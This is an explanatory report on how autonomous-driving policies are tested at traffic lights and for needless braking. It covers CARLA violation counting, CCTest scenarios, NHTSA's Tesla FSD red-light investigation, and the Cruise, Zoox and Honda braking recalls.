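The Transformer policy's high violation rate is partly a result of how CARLA counts violations. In about 84% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. They suggest the policy learned a different rule from the test's. In training, the policy received a penalty if any part of the car touched the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes, even if it is already past the line.

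When the light turns red, a car may have passed the stop line but not yet reached the edge of the crossing road. It has made a mistake if the law requires cars to reach that edge before red, but not if they only need to have crossed the stop line.

The counting rule probably doesn't explain all of these violations, because there are too many of them. Suppose the intersection begins 5 m beyond the line and the car is 4.5 m long. At 30 km/h, the car needs 1.1 seconds from the moment its front crosses the line until its rear is inside the intersection. If the light turns red every 30 seconds and cars pass at random times, it would turn red during those 1.1 seconds for about 4% of them. Even with ten signals per kilometre, that would produce only 0.4 violations per kilometre. The policy had between 2.2 and 3.7 per kilometre on the three sets of CARLA routes in the study, so it must often have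 entered late in the yellow or lingered beyond the line.

The policy's training makes both plausible. Each colour lasted from 0.5 to 10 seconds, so the policy could infer little from a yellow light about how much time it had left, and the reward contained no penalty for crossing on yellow. Gigaflow had far fewer violations even though, as far as the researchers know, its lights and rewards worked in much the same way. If the stop line is the limit, most of the 84% are therefore counting errors, but some probably also involve bad decisions at yellow. The inspection established where the car was when the light changed, but not whether it could have stopped.

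The other 16%, about 18 violations, were clear driving errors in which the car went round the stop line through the oncoming lane. The training simulator did not count these. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection on a red light.

An automatic count should therefore record, in addition to the total, the colour of the light at each crossing when the front of the car passes the line and again when the car enters the intersection. It should also record the car's speed and distance when the yellow began. A tester can then distinguish a car that drove through a steady red from one that could no longer stop, and can recalculate the total under a different legal rule.

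Every stop-sign violation lowers the CARLA score by the same rule, so the total doesn't show how many violations were dangerous. Of the 117 violations the paper's researchers watched, only 14% were dangerous. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to, and in 24% it gave way but stopped before or after the sign.

### Tests at the point between stopping and going

Ordinary routes may never put a car in the hardest position at a signal, where stopping and getting across are both barely possible. Li and colleagues designed CCTest (critical configuration testing) to create this position deliberately. They had already used the method on four modular systems in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024).

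The tests first measured how much distance each car needs to brake and how quickly it accelerates. They then placed the car exactly its braking distance from the intersection and turned the light yellow at that moment. The light stays yellow for 3 seconds, then is red in all directions for another 2, so a car that crosses has 5 seconds to clear the 20 m intersection. Another car is parked beyond the exit.

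The researchers varied the position of the parked car. They ran each case five times because CARLA's simulated sensor data differ slightly between runs. They chose cases in which the tested car had at least one safe option, so a failure is evidence against the policy. On the leaderboard, by contrast, another car may run a red light and hit the side of the tested car, which may have had no way to avoid the collision.

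| Policy | Moving at 4 m/s when the light turns yellow | Starting from rest at the line | Facing a steady red |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Crossed safely in every run | Crossed safely unless the parked car was within 3 m of the exit | Drove through |
| MILE | Crossed safely unless the parked car stood at the exit | Was sometimes still inside when the side light turned green | Drove through |
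| Transfuser | Stopped in every run | Stayed put in every run | Not reported |
| LMDrive | Turned right instead of going straight on | Never left the intersection in time | Drove through |

InterFuser's almost perfect results at yellow lights are misleading because crossing was safe in nearly all of these cases, so a policy that ignores traffic lights would also have passed. Li and colleagues discovered this only because they looked more closely and saw InterFuser and MILE drive through steady red lights.

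Transfuser's results have the opposite weakness. They do not show whether it would ever cross on yellow when it should, because stopping was its only safe option. At its top speed of 4 m/s, it can brake within 1.9 m, but it needs about 5.5 seconds to travel the 21.9 m required to clear the intersection and has only 5 seconds. By contrast, three of the four modular systems both stopped safely and crossed safely in different cases.

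A tester could avoid both problems by adding cases on either side of the critical point. A car farther from the intersection has to stop, so a policy that always goes will fail. A policy that always brakes will fail when the car is too close to stop comfortably but can easily clear the intersection, because it should go. The test should also include steady red and steady green lights, since a policy that handles the difficult case can still fail the easy ones.

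The leaderboard runs did reveal faults in InterFuser and MILE. Li and colleagues report that most red-light violations happened when the light had been red for a while, so these were driving errors, unlike most of the violations in the self-play study. The leaderboard runs also revealed a fault that CCTest missed. InterFuser usually stopped for red lights in the middle of the road, well short of the junction, and then often waited through several signal cycles. It ran out of time on 12 of the 36 Longest6 routes.

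InterFuser ran some red lights and stopped in the wrong place for others, yet it had the highest leaderboard score on all four sets of routes. Transfuser came second, although it caused the most collisions in ordinary traffic. This is partly because the leaderboard doesn't consider who was at fault. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, and each of these lowered the tested policy's score as if the policy had been responsible.

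CCTest was better than the leaderboard at finding dangerous behaviour where roads merge. It produced accidents there for all four policies, while the leaderboard found none for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive. The two methods are therefore complementary. However, these four policies are too slow and too old for their failure rates to describe current systems. None exceeded 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), and Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults that would appear at higher speeds.

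### What simulation leaves out

Simulated drives provide little evidence about how policies handle some conditions that make real signals hard to read. The CARLA leaderboard includes sunset, rain, fog and night, but a rendered image may not reproduce how a low sun washes out a lamp or how a particular camera responds to it. Glare can't affect a policy that receives the light's colour directly. NAVSIM's real images include real glare, but only as much as the recording cars encountered.

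A simulator also contains only the signal heads its designers modelled. A policy that recognises all of them may still fail at one they left out, such as a horizontal signal, a temporary signal at roadworks or a signal the wind has turned towards another lane.

A simulator can include dark signals and still teach or test the wrong rule for them. The self-play study switched off all traffic lights in half of its training episodes, but penalised cars only for crossing the line at a red light. Its policies could therefore learn to drive through a dark signal without stopping. NAVSIM's traffic-light check would also miss this error, because it detects only crossings at red.

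Human drivers' reactions matter most for false stops. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the car behind follows a rule that continually adjusts its speed to the car in front, so it will usually brake in time if the tested car stops at a green light. A real driver would not expect this stop and might brake too late. In NAVSIM, a replayed car can hit the stopped car from behind, but the score normally excludes such collisions because it counts only those for which the tested car is responsible. A low collision count in these simulators is therefore poor evidence that a policy's false stops are harmless.

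## Federal records of Teslas entering intersections on red

Simulators leave out the people who supervise real cars, but these people play a large part in the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA is investigating red-light violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives along a route the driver has chosen. Levin (2025) notes in *Tesla Has Big Robotaxi Dreams. FSD Is Running Red Lights* that FSD's only sensors are cameras.

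### How a defect investigation works

NHTSA relies heavily on two kinds of report, one of which is complaints from vehicle owners. Owners can complain online, by phone or by post, and NHTSA staff review and publish every complaint. Complaining is voluntary, and a driver often has no evidence except memory or a dashcam video.

A 2021 rule called the Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. The 30-second window covers crashes where the driver switched the system off just before impact, but also some where the driver had been in control for most of that time. A car that runs a red light without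 hitting anything produces no crash report.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains that staff consider how often a possible defect occurs and how much harm it could do. Most investigations start with a preliminary evaluation, which should take up to four months according to an older NHTSA presentation. The agency sends the manufacturer questions, and the evaluation then ends in a recall, a closure or an upgrade to an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study with a target of 12 months. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) notes that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. A manufacturer can recall its cars voluntarily at any stage, and for a software fault the recall can be an update that the car downloads.

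A preliminary evaluation therefore means that NHTSA has seen enough reports to ask questions. It is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### The reports behind the investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers all Teslas equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. These totals include several kinds of traffic violation.

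| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All incidents | 44 | 11 | 3 |

The rows do not add up to the totals, partly because some reports allege more than one violation.

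In each of the six red-light crash reports, the Tesla entered the intersection against the light and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Among the 18 complaints and the media report, some allege that the car did not stop fully or did not stay stopped until the light changed, and others that it did not correctly detect the light's colour and show it on the screen. NHTSA gives only a combined total for these allegations, so the number of cars that crossed on red is unknown.

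The records contain one crash report for every three complaints about red lights, but only one for every nine about opposing lanes. Drivers may find it harder to correct a red-light error in time, or they may be quicker to complain about a car that heads into oncoming traffic, but the numbers are too small to tell.

### Cars that stopped and then drove on

At least some of the cars came to a complete stop and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, although it may have stopped only because of the vehicle in front. There are several possible reasons for then setting off:

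- The car followed another lane's light, such as a green arrow for left turns.
- It briefly misread its own light as green.
- It applied the wrong rule, for example by treating the red light as a stop sign.
- It responded to other traffic, such as cars moving off in the next lane.

The first two cases are perception errors, and the other two are policy errors. All four look the same to an outside observer, but better colour recognition would not help a car that treats red lights as stop signs.

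Misreading a red light for a tenth of a second is more dangerous for a waiting car, which may set off, than for an approaching one, which brakes slightly later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a waiting car's software reads the light ten times a second and each reading independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false green. Over a one-minute wait, the chance of at least one false green in 600 readings is about 6%. Requiring several green readings in a row can reduce this risk, but it does not help if the misreading lasts, as it might when there is glare or the software mistakes another lane's light for its own.

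The driver also has little time to respond. If the driver takes two seconds to brake, a car that pulls away at an ordinary rate travels about 5 m before it stops again, as calculated earlier. Some complainants say that FSD gave no warning before it acted. NHTSA is focusing on whether FSD's unexpected actions leave the driver enough time to supervise.

### Repeated incidents in Joppa, Maryland

NHTSA consulted the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police before opening the investigation, and learned that several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa. It concluded that the problem might be repeatable.

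Several FSD errors at the same intersection would be very unlikely if errors occurred at random across the hundreds of thousands of American traffic signals, so something about the intersection probably contributed. The signal could be hard to see, another lane's light could be more visible to the camera, or the map could connect the lane to the wrong light. But heavy traffic or unusually careful police reporting could also have made an ordinary intersection stand out, and NHTSA does not say how many Teslas passed through it without trouble.

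A repeatable error is easier to investigate. A tester could approach the Joppa signal many times with the same software, changing one thing at a time, for example by correcting the map or shielding the neighbouring light. If the error disappeared only after the map was corrected, the cause would be much clearer than it is from a single crash.

NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem at this intersection, but does not say how. A corrected map entry would help only in Joppa, while retraining the network might also help at similar intersections. Other intersections could have the same fault without producing a cluster of reports, because fewer Teslas use them.

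### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla 11 requests in a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It asked for a timeline of every crash, confirmed or alleged, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Each timeline was to include:

- how the system classified the signal, and whether it was right
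- whether this reading conflicted with the map
- what the system planned to do
- what it showed the driver, and any warnings it gave
- when the car stopped or set off
- when the driver steered, braked or accelerated

An investigator could use such a timeline to find the step that failed. The cases below are hypothetical, and the light is red in all of them.

| The system's reading | Its plan | What happens | Likely error |
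|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Go | The car enters | Perception: wrong colour or another lane's light |
| No signal, although the map shows one | Go | The car enters | Perception, and poor handling of the conflict with the map |
| Red | Go | The car enters | Policy |
| Red | Stay stopped | The driver presses the accelerator | Driver |
| Red | Stay stopped | The car moves without any input from the driver | Control of the motor or brakes |

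The timing of each log entry also helps distinguish a late reading from a policy error. Suppose a car approaches at 50 km/h and its log changes from green to red 10 m before the line, although the light has been red for several seconds. To stop at the line, the car would have to brake at 9.6 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. The policy could not have prevented the overshoot, so the error is the late reading. If the log had changed 40 m before the line, the car could have stopped by braking at 2.4 m/s², and driving on would have been a policy error.

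This separation is less certain for an end-to-end network, because its planned path may not depend on the signal reading it displays. In that case, a log showing "red" and "go" would prove that the system as a whole acted wrongly, but not that the path-planning part had detected the red light. Tesla could check whether the path depends on the light's colour by changing that colour in the recorded images, as suggested earlier.

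Drivers' own recordings provide weaker evidence. In a reposted copy of one complaint to NHTSA, a driver says dashcam footage confirmed that FSD failed to recognise a red light and took the wrong path. The footage could show that the car drove on through a red light, but not what the software had detected, unless it also captured the car's screen.

For every incident, including those without a crash, NHTSA also asked Tesla whether the car alerted the driver, how long before the violation, and at what speed. An alert half a second before the car crosses the line does little to help a driver who needs two seconds to brake. For crashes, Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Investigators could check this assessment against the times in the logs.

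NHTSA also asked how FSD resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras, what tests Tesla has run, which software changes it has made, and how much those changes reduced violations. The agency did not list unneeded stops as violations, so the violation counts it requested would not show whether an update also made cars stop at green lights.

### Tesla's replies and position

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on ten of the 11 requests, and NHTSA agreed. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons. Tesla said it was unduly burdensome to answer two other large requests from the agency at the same time. A keyword search for traffic violations had also left 8,313 records for its staff to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla said the search returned many unrelated records, so 8,313 is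 not a count of violations.

In February, NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to supply vehicle logs and video. In March, the agency moved the deadline for Tesla's records of tests and software changes to 13 April. An NHTSA memo of 20 March set dates for the crash timelines, the last of them 17 April. Tesla was to provide the agreed data where it had them and a written account otherwise, so investigators may have to rely on Tesla's description of some crashes instead of a log.

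That memo is the latest document in the public file, which contains neither Tesla's answers nor a decision to close or upgrade the case. The investigation therefore appears to have remained a preliminary evaluation for more than a year. The case NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 was a separate one about FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's documents on this investigation describe 58 incidents, of which 14 were crashes, whereas Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) describes it as covering 58 crashes and being one step short of a recall demand.

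Tesla says FSD is a Level 2 system that requires a fully attentive driver at all times. Under that description, the driver is responsible for obeying the light, but may not have enough time to correct the car. According to TribLive, Tesla did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the investigation, but it updated FSD that week. TribLive did not link the update to red lights.

### Railway crossings and a stop sign

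Similar failures may occur at railway crossings, where the car must stop for flashing red lights and usually a barrier. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six Tesla drivers told NBC News in September 2025 about problems with FSD at crossings, and four provided videos. NBC also found more than 40 accounts on social media. Later that month, two senators sent NHTSA a letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), asking it to investigate. NHTSA included railway crossings in PE25012, which it opened eight days after the letter.

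The table below separates what recordings and official reports show from what is still alleged or unknown in the incidents that Electrek reported in 2026. The last of them happened in 2025.

| Incident | What recordings or official reports show | What is alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| California, reported in March 2026 | A Tesla drives through lowered crossing barriers | Which version of FSD it was using, and why it did not stop |
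| Texas, reported in April 2026 | A Tesla breaks through a crossing gate shortly before a train arrives | The owner says he had to accelerate hard to clear the tracks |
| Railway crossing, August 2026 | A Tesla with its self-driving indicator on approaches flashing signals at 9 mph | The driver says it was using version 14.3.7 and would have gone onto the tracks |
| Stop sign in New Jersey, July 2025 | A Tesla with driver assistance on fails to stop and hits another car, killing its driver | Whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, and what caused the crash |

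Electrek reports that in the August incident the car slowed and then tried to cross as the train was coming. It may have treated the flashing red lights as it would at an ordinary intersection, where they work like a stop sign. Or it may have detected the signals too late or not at all, and slowed for some other reason. The driver braked, so nobody knows what the car would have done. At 9 mph (4 m/s), it could still have stopped comfortably in less than 3 m.

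A video can also make a failure look clearer than it was. NBC filmed a driver having to stop a Tesla at a crossing, but Carscoops points out that the signals had only just come on and the barriers were not yet halfway down. The car may have needed another moment to respond. For the March incident, Electrek (2026) had asked the owner which version of FSD was running and was waiting for an answer.

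The stop-sign crash shows how little a published crash report may reveal. Police said that a Model 3 failed to stop and hit a car turning left. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched their account to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. Both gave the same township, month and model, and their times were three minutes apart. Tesla marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" but withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was suitable for the system.

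Electrek thinks the car was more likely using FSD than Autopilot because Autopilot does not respond to stop signs. But for the same reason, a car on Autopilot would drive past one. The reported speed of 4 mph before the crash would fit a car rolling past the sign but is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact. Electrek also speculates that the driver may have pressed the accelerator. A full log could settle most of these questions.

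NHTSA listed no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months after this crash, so the crash was not among the 58 incidents. The cause was clearer in 2022, when Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD was rolling through stop signs. A car that slows for a sign and then rolls past it has probably detected the sign, which suggests a policy error.

### Why the reports do not give an error rate

Complaints and crash reports do not show how many times cars using FSD approached a red light, so they do not give an overshoot rate. If the cars made 500 million such approaches (an invented figure), the 25 red-light reports would amount to one per 20 million approaches. If only one violation in 1,000 led to a report, the true rate would be one per 20,000. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on, which would help estimate the number of approaches, but the number of signals per mile varies.

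The number of complaints also depends on publicity. The 18 complaints that NHTSA added by December all have higher reference numbers than the 44 in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), so drivers probably filed them after the investigation opened. The first 44 are spread over about 98,000 reference numbers and the next 18 over about 11,000. If NHTSA numbers complaints in order, such complaints became nearly four times as common. FSD may have become worse or more widely used, but news of the investigation could also have prompted drivers to complain, and NHTSA's staff may have searched more thoroughly.

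Crash reports should be more complete, since manufacturers must file them, but some of Tesla's arrived late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit to find out why, and whether any were still missing. Tesla blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA says in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused crashes to be under-reported during part of the period.

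Outsiders also cannot sort the published reports by cause. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts 99.9% of its reports in the same way as the one from New Jersey. The redactions hide the description of the crash, so readers cannot tell whether a car drove straight through a red light or stopped first. Readers also cannot check whether an update reduced the number of crashes, because the software version is hidden.

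Supervising drivers also keep an unknown number of FSD's errors out of the records. Suppose FSD would wrongly enter on red 10,000 times in a year, drivers stop the car 99% of the time, and one in ten of the remaining 100 violations ends in a crash. The records would then contain ten crashes. If an update halved FSD's errors to 5,000 but drivers became less attentive and stopped only 98% of them, there would again be 100 violations and ten crashes. With no driver to intervene, the same errors would cause 1,000 crashes before the update and 500 after it.

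## Records and tests of braking without cause

NHTSA also investigated unneeded braking in Teslas and ended the investigation in June 2026 without a recall. Cruise and Zoox, two developers of driverless cars, recalled their software after other road users ran into the back of cars that had braked hard.

### Teslas that slowed on clear highways

NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints about Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys from model years 2021 and 2022, an estimated 416,000 cars. Eleven weeks later, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter that it had received 758 complaints. Publicity probably accounts for some of the increase, since complaints rose around the time the investigation opened and around a recall and news coverage.

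NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives the final figures. The case had grown to cover 695,000 cars, with 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or about 25,900 in total without duplicates. Tesla's reports outnumbered the complaints to the agency by about 22 to 1, which suggests how incomplete public complaints can be.

The cars slowed while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, is a separate system in these cars and gives a warning when it acts. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. These figures imply an average deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s², which ranges from mild slowing to nearly an emergency stop.

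NHTSA found no crashes and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". A calculation supports this for ordinary following distances. Suppose a car is 30 m behind a Tesla, both at 30 m/s, and the Tesla slows by 20 mph over three seconds. If the driver behind does nothing, the cars collide after almost five seconds, which is ample time to brake. A driver following at 10 m would have about 2.6 seconds, or 1.6 if the Tesla slowed by the same amount in one second.

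The Tesla drivers also helped limit the danger, typically by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. Most drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator experiment failed to press the accelerator in time, though the simulated car braked hard and sounded a collision warning.

The absence of crashes does not prove the risk is negligible. If the 25,900 reports were independent events and any crash would have appeared among them, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 8,600 events (the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated as three divided by the number of events). NHTSA notes that closing the case does not mean it has concluded that there is no defect.

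Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Two software updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may have worked, but some owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped complaining. The investigation covered only two model years, so the decline does not show how often newer Teslas brake without cause.

### Driverless cars struck from behind

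Cruise was General Motors' driverless-car company. When NHTSA opened its investigation in December 2022, the agency's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) listed 242 cars and three crashes, two with injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) states that in all three, the car braked hard in response to another road user quickly approaching from behind. A safety driver was in the driver's seat each time.

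NHTSA then collected data on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software had braked hard. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) explains that the agency selected these by measures such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. The figure therefore includes correct stops for real hazards and is not a count of spurious critical situations. NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist).

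Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024 but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had identified only eight collisions that might be related, and had given the agency data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The data are relevant but do not settle the disagreement, because a driver can often see why a human ahead brakes hard, but cannot see a collision that a driverless car's software has wrongly predicted.

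The Zoox case began with two crashes in April 2024, which Zoox described in its recall documents. Both involved converted Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

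In the San Francisco crash, braking was the wrong action even if the software had been right to expect danger. Slowing down can prevent a collision with something ahead, but it makes being hit from behind more likely.

To find similar events without judging each one by eye, NHTSA asked Zoox in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) for every time its software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). It also asked for details of any collision after rapid braking for a road user whose front was not ahead of the car's front when the braking began. This second criterion depends only on positions, so two investigators would apply it in the same way. It would still include some justified braking, such as braking for a cyclist beside the car who is about to swerve in front of it.

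The agency also requested the path the software predicted for each road user who influenced the decision to brake, and the software's confidence in that prediction. An investigator can compare these with what the road user did to determine whether the prediction was wrong, or was sensible but followed by excessive braking.

By the time the case closed, NHTSA had linked Zoox's braking to four collisions, according to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox argued that neither fault was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was slight. It still recalled the software of 258 vehicles in March 2025. Zoox had already updated the software by then, and it reported no repeat of either fault after April 2024.

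Two months after that recall, Zoox issued another one for the opposite error. Shepardson (2025) reported that a Zoox robotaxi had collided with a car in Las Vegas. The software could make a wrong prediction when another vehicle slowly approached from the side and stopped, which might leave the robotaxi unable to avoid a crash. There is no evidence that the earlier update caused this fault. But developers who reduce needless braking by making the software predict fewer collisions need to check that it still predicts real ones.

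### Emergency braking in Hondas

Two investigations of Honda's automatic emergency braking (AEB) suggest that unneeded braking can do considerably more harm than the Tesla case indicates. AEB is meant to intervene only in emergencies, but like a self-driving car, it has to tell hazards from harmless objects.

NHTSA received 1,294 complaints of braking without cause in the 2017–2022 CR-V and 2018–2022 Accord. Of these, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Including reports from Honda, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents might be related to the braking. Some owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or described it as normal. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in 2024.

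In January 2025 NHTSA did the same for the Honda Insight and Passport. That case covers about 295,000 vehicles. Its second stage began with 475 reports, in which NHTSA counted three crashes and eight injured people. CarComplaints.com's *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* lists the case as pending, with no recall.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed without a recall, June 2026 |
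| Cruise | 7,632 hard-braking events, including justified ones | 10 | Recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox | 4 collisions | 4 | Recall, March 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints, plus reports from Honda | 47 | Upgraded, 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | Upgraded, January 2025 |

About 2.4% of the complaints about the CR-V and Accord alleged a crash, while none of the reports about Teslas did. AEB can brake much harder than cruise control normally does, which may explain much of the difference. Honda owners may also have ignored milder incidents and complained only about frightening ones.

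### Proven and suspected causes

Investigators know more about why the driverless cars braked than why the Teslas or Hondas did, because Cruise and Zoox identified causes in their recall documents.

| Suggested cause | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of another road user's path | Cruise and Zoox both reported it | Well established |
| Less precise sensing of a road user very close behind | Cruise reported it | Established for Cruise |
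| Shadows on the road | Many Tesla complaints mention them | Plausible |
| Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone | Some of Tesla's data fit the timing | Plausible |
| Radar reflections from bridges or metal objects | A known weakness of radar, but not confirmed in these cases | Conjecture |
| Wrong speed-limit data | None in NHTSA's findings | Conjecture |

Shadows could plausibly cause needless braking because a camera may mistake a dark patch on the road for an object. But many highways have shadows on a sunny day, so drivers would often mention them even if they had no effect. A tester could check by driving the same stretch repeatedly, with and without the shadow, and counting how often the car brakes.

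Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021, and complaints began to rise that November. Radar measures distance directly but often cannot tell how high an object is, so a bridge can look like a stationary obstacle in the lane. Radar reflections from bridges can't explain braking in cars that no longer used radar. Dropping radar may have removed this source of false alarms and introduced another.

If a map wrongly gave a limit of 45 mph on a 65 mph road, a car that followed the map would slow by 20 mph, which matches the larger speed losses that Tesla drivers reported. The car would slow without its software having detected a false hazard. A log of the car's target speed would show whether this happened, since the target would drop just before the car slowed.

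### False alarms when hazards are rare

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system can brake needlessly more often than it brakes for good reason. A system that decides ten times a second whether to brake makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly 360 times a day.

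Suppose the car meets a real emergency once every 1,000 hours (an invented figure). Even if it brakes for every one, it will brake needlessly 36 times for every necessary emergency stop. To make needless and necessary stops equally common, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to one in 36 million.

Red lights are much more common than emergencies. At the original rate of one in a million, a car that meets 20 red lights an hour would make about 560 correct stops for each needless one. A designer can therefore accept weaker evidence for a red light at a mapped junction than for an obstacle on an open highway.

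A car can reduce false alarms by braking only after several detections in a row. The table is calculated for a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), assuming that each reading independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detection. The last column applies to a car that could have stopped just in time by braking at 8 m/s² from the first detection.

| Detections required | Needless braking | Added delay | Extra distance | Impact speed |
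|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 times an hour | None | None | No impact |
| 2 | Once in 28 hours | 0.1 s | 3 m | 25 km/h |
| 3 | Once in 28,000 hours | 0.2 s | 6 m | 35 km/h |
| 5 | Once in 28 billion hours | 0.4 s | 12 m | 50 km/h |

Each extra detection required makes false alarms a thousand times rarer because the probabilities multiply. If one false detection has a probability of 0.001, two in a row have a probability of 0.001² and three have 0.001³. But a delay of 0.4 seconds turns a stop just short of an obstacle into a collision at 50 km/h.

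Requiring several detections in a row helps much less when errors persist, as when a car keeps misreading a red light. Suppose each false detection caused by a shadow has a 90% chance of persisting to the next reading. Requiring five detections in a row then removes only about a third of the false alarms, because about 66% (0.9⁴) of them last that long.

Requiring several detections in a row can also delay the response to real hazards by more than the table shows. If the system detects a real obstacle in 95% of readings, the chance that it does so in all of the first five is 77%. In the other cases, the car starts braking later.

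A car can recover some of the lost distance by braking gently while it waits for confirmation. In the five-detection example, braking at 2 m/s² during the 0.4 seconds shortens the stopping distance by about 3 m and lowers the impact speed from 50 to 43 km/h. If the detection is false, the car has slowed by less than 3 km/h. A second kind of sensor can help more if its errors have different causes. For example, a shadow does not affect radar or lidar.

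### The American false-activation tests

The US rule on AEB, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, includes two tests for unneeded braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* specifies both scenes:

- **Steel plate:** the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks, 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick.
- **Pass-through:** the car drives between two stationary dummy cars that are 4.5 m apart.

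The tester drives toward the plate or the gap in daylight, holding 80 km/h from five seconds (111 m) before it. In some runs the tester does not brake, and in others the tester starts braking 1.1 seconds before the plate or the gap, hard enough to slow an ordinary car at 0.4 g. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to whatever braking the tester applies.

This limit allows some braking that drivers would notice. A Tesla that lost 10 mph over three seconds slowed at an average of 1.5 m/s², so it could pass if its peak deceleration also stayed below the limit. A car would fail for hard braking of the kind that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls, but only if it braked that way in one of the two scenes.

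UN Regulation No. 131, which covers emergency braking in lorries and buses, has a similar pass-through test at 50 km/h, also with a gap of 4.5 m.

The American standard became final in May 2024 and applies to most new cars made from September 2029. A lawsuit over it was still before a federal appeals court early in 2026 (Hulshof, 2026, *FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American safety group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous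 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### Two scenes and the open road

The two scenes can reveal specific faults. If a car brakes for the steel plate, its software probably treats a flat metal object as an obstacle, and it will do so again at roadworks. But passing them is weak evidence of how often a car will brake needlessly elsewhere.

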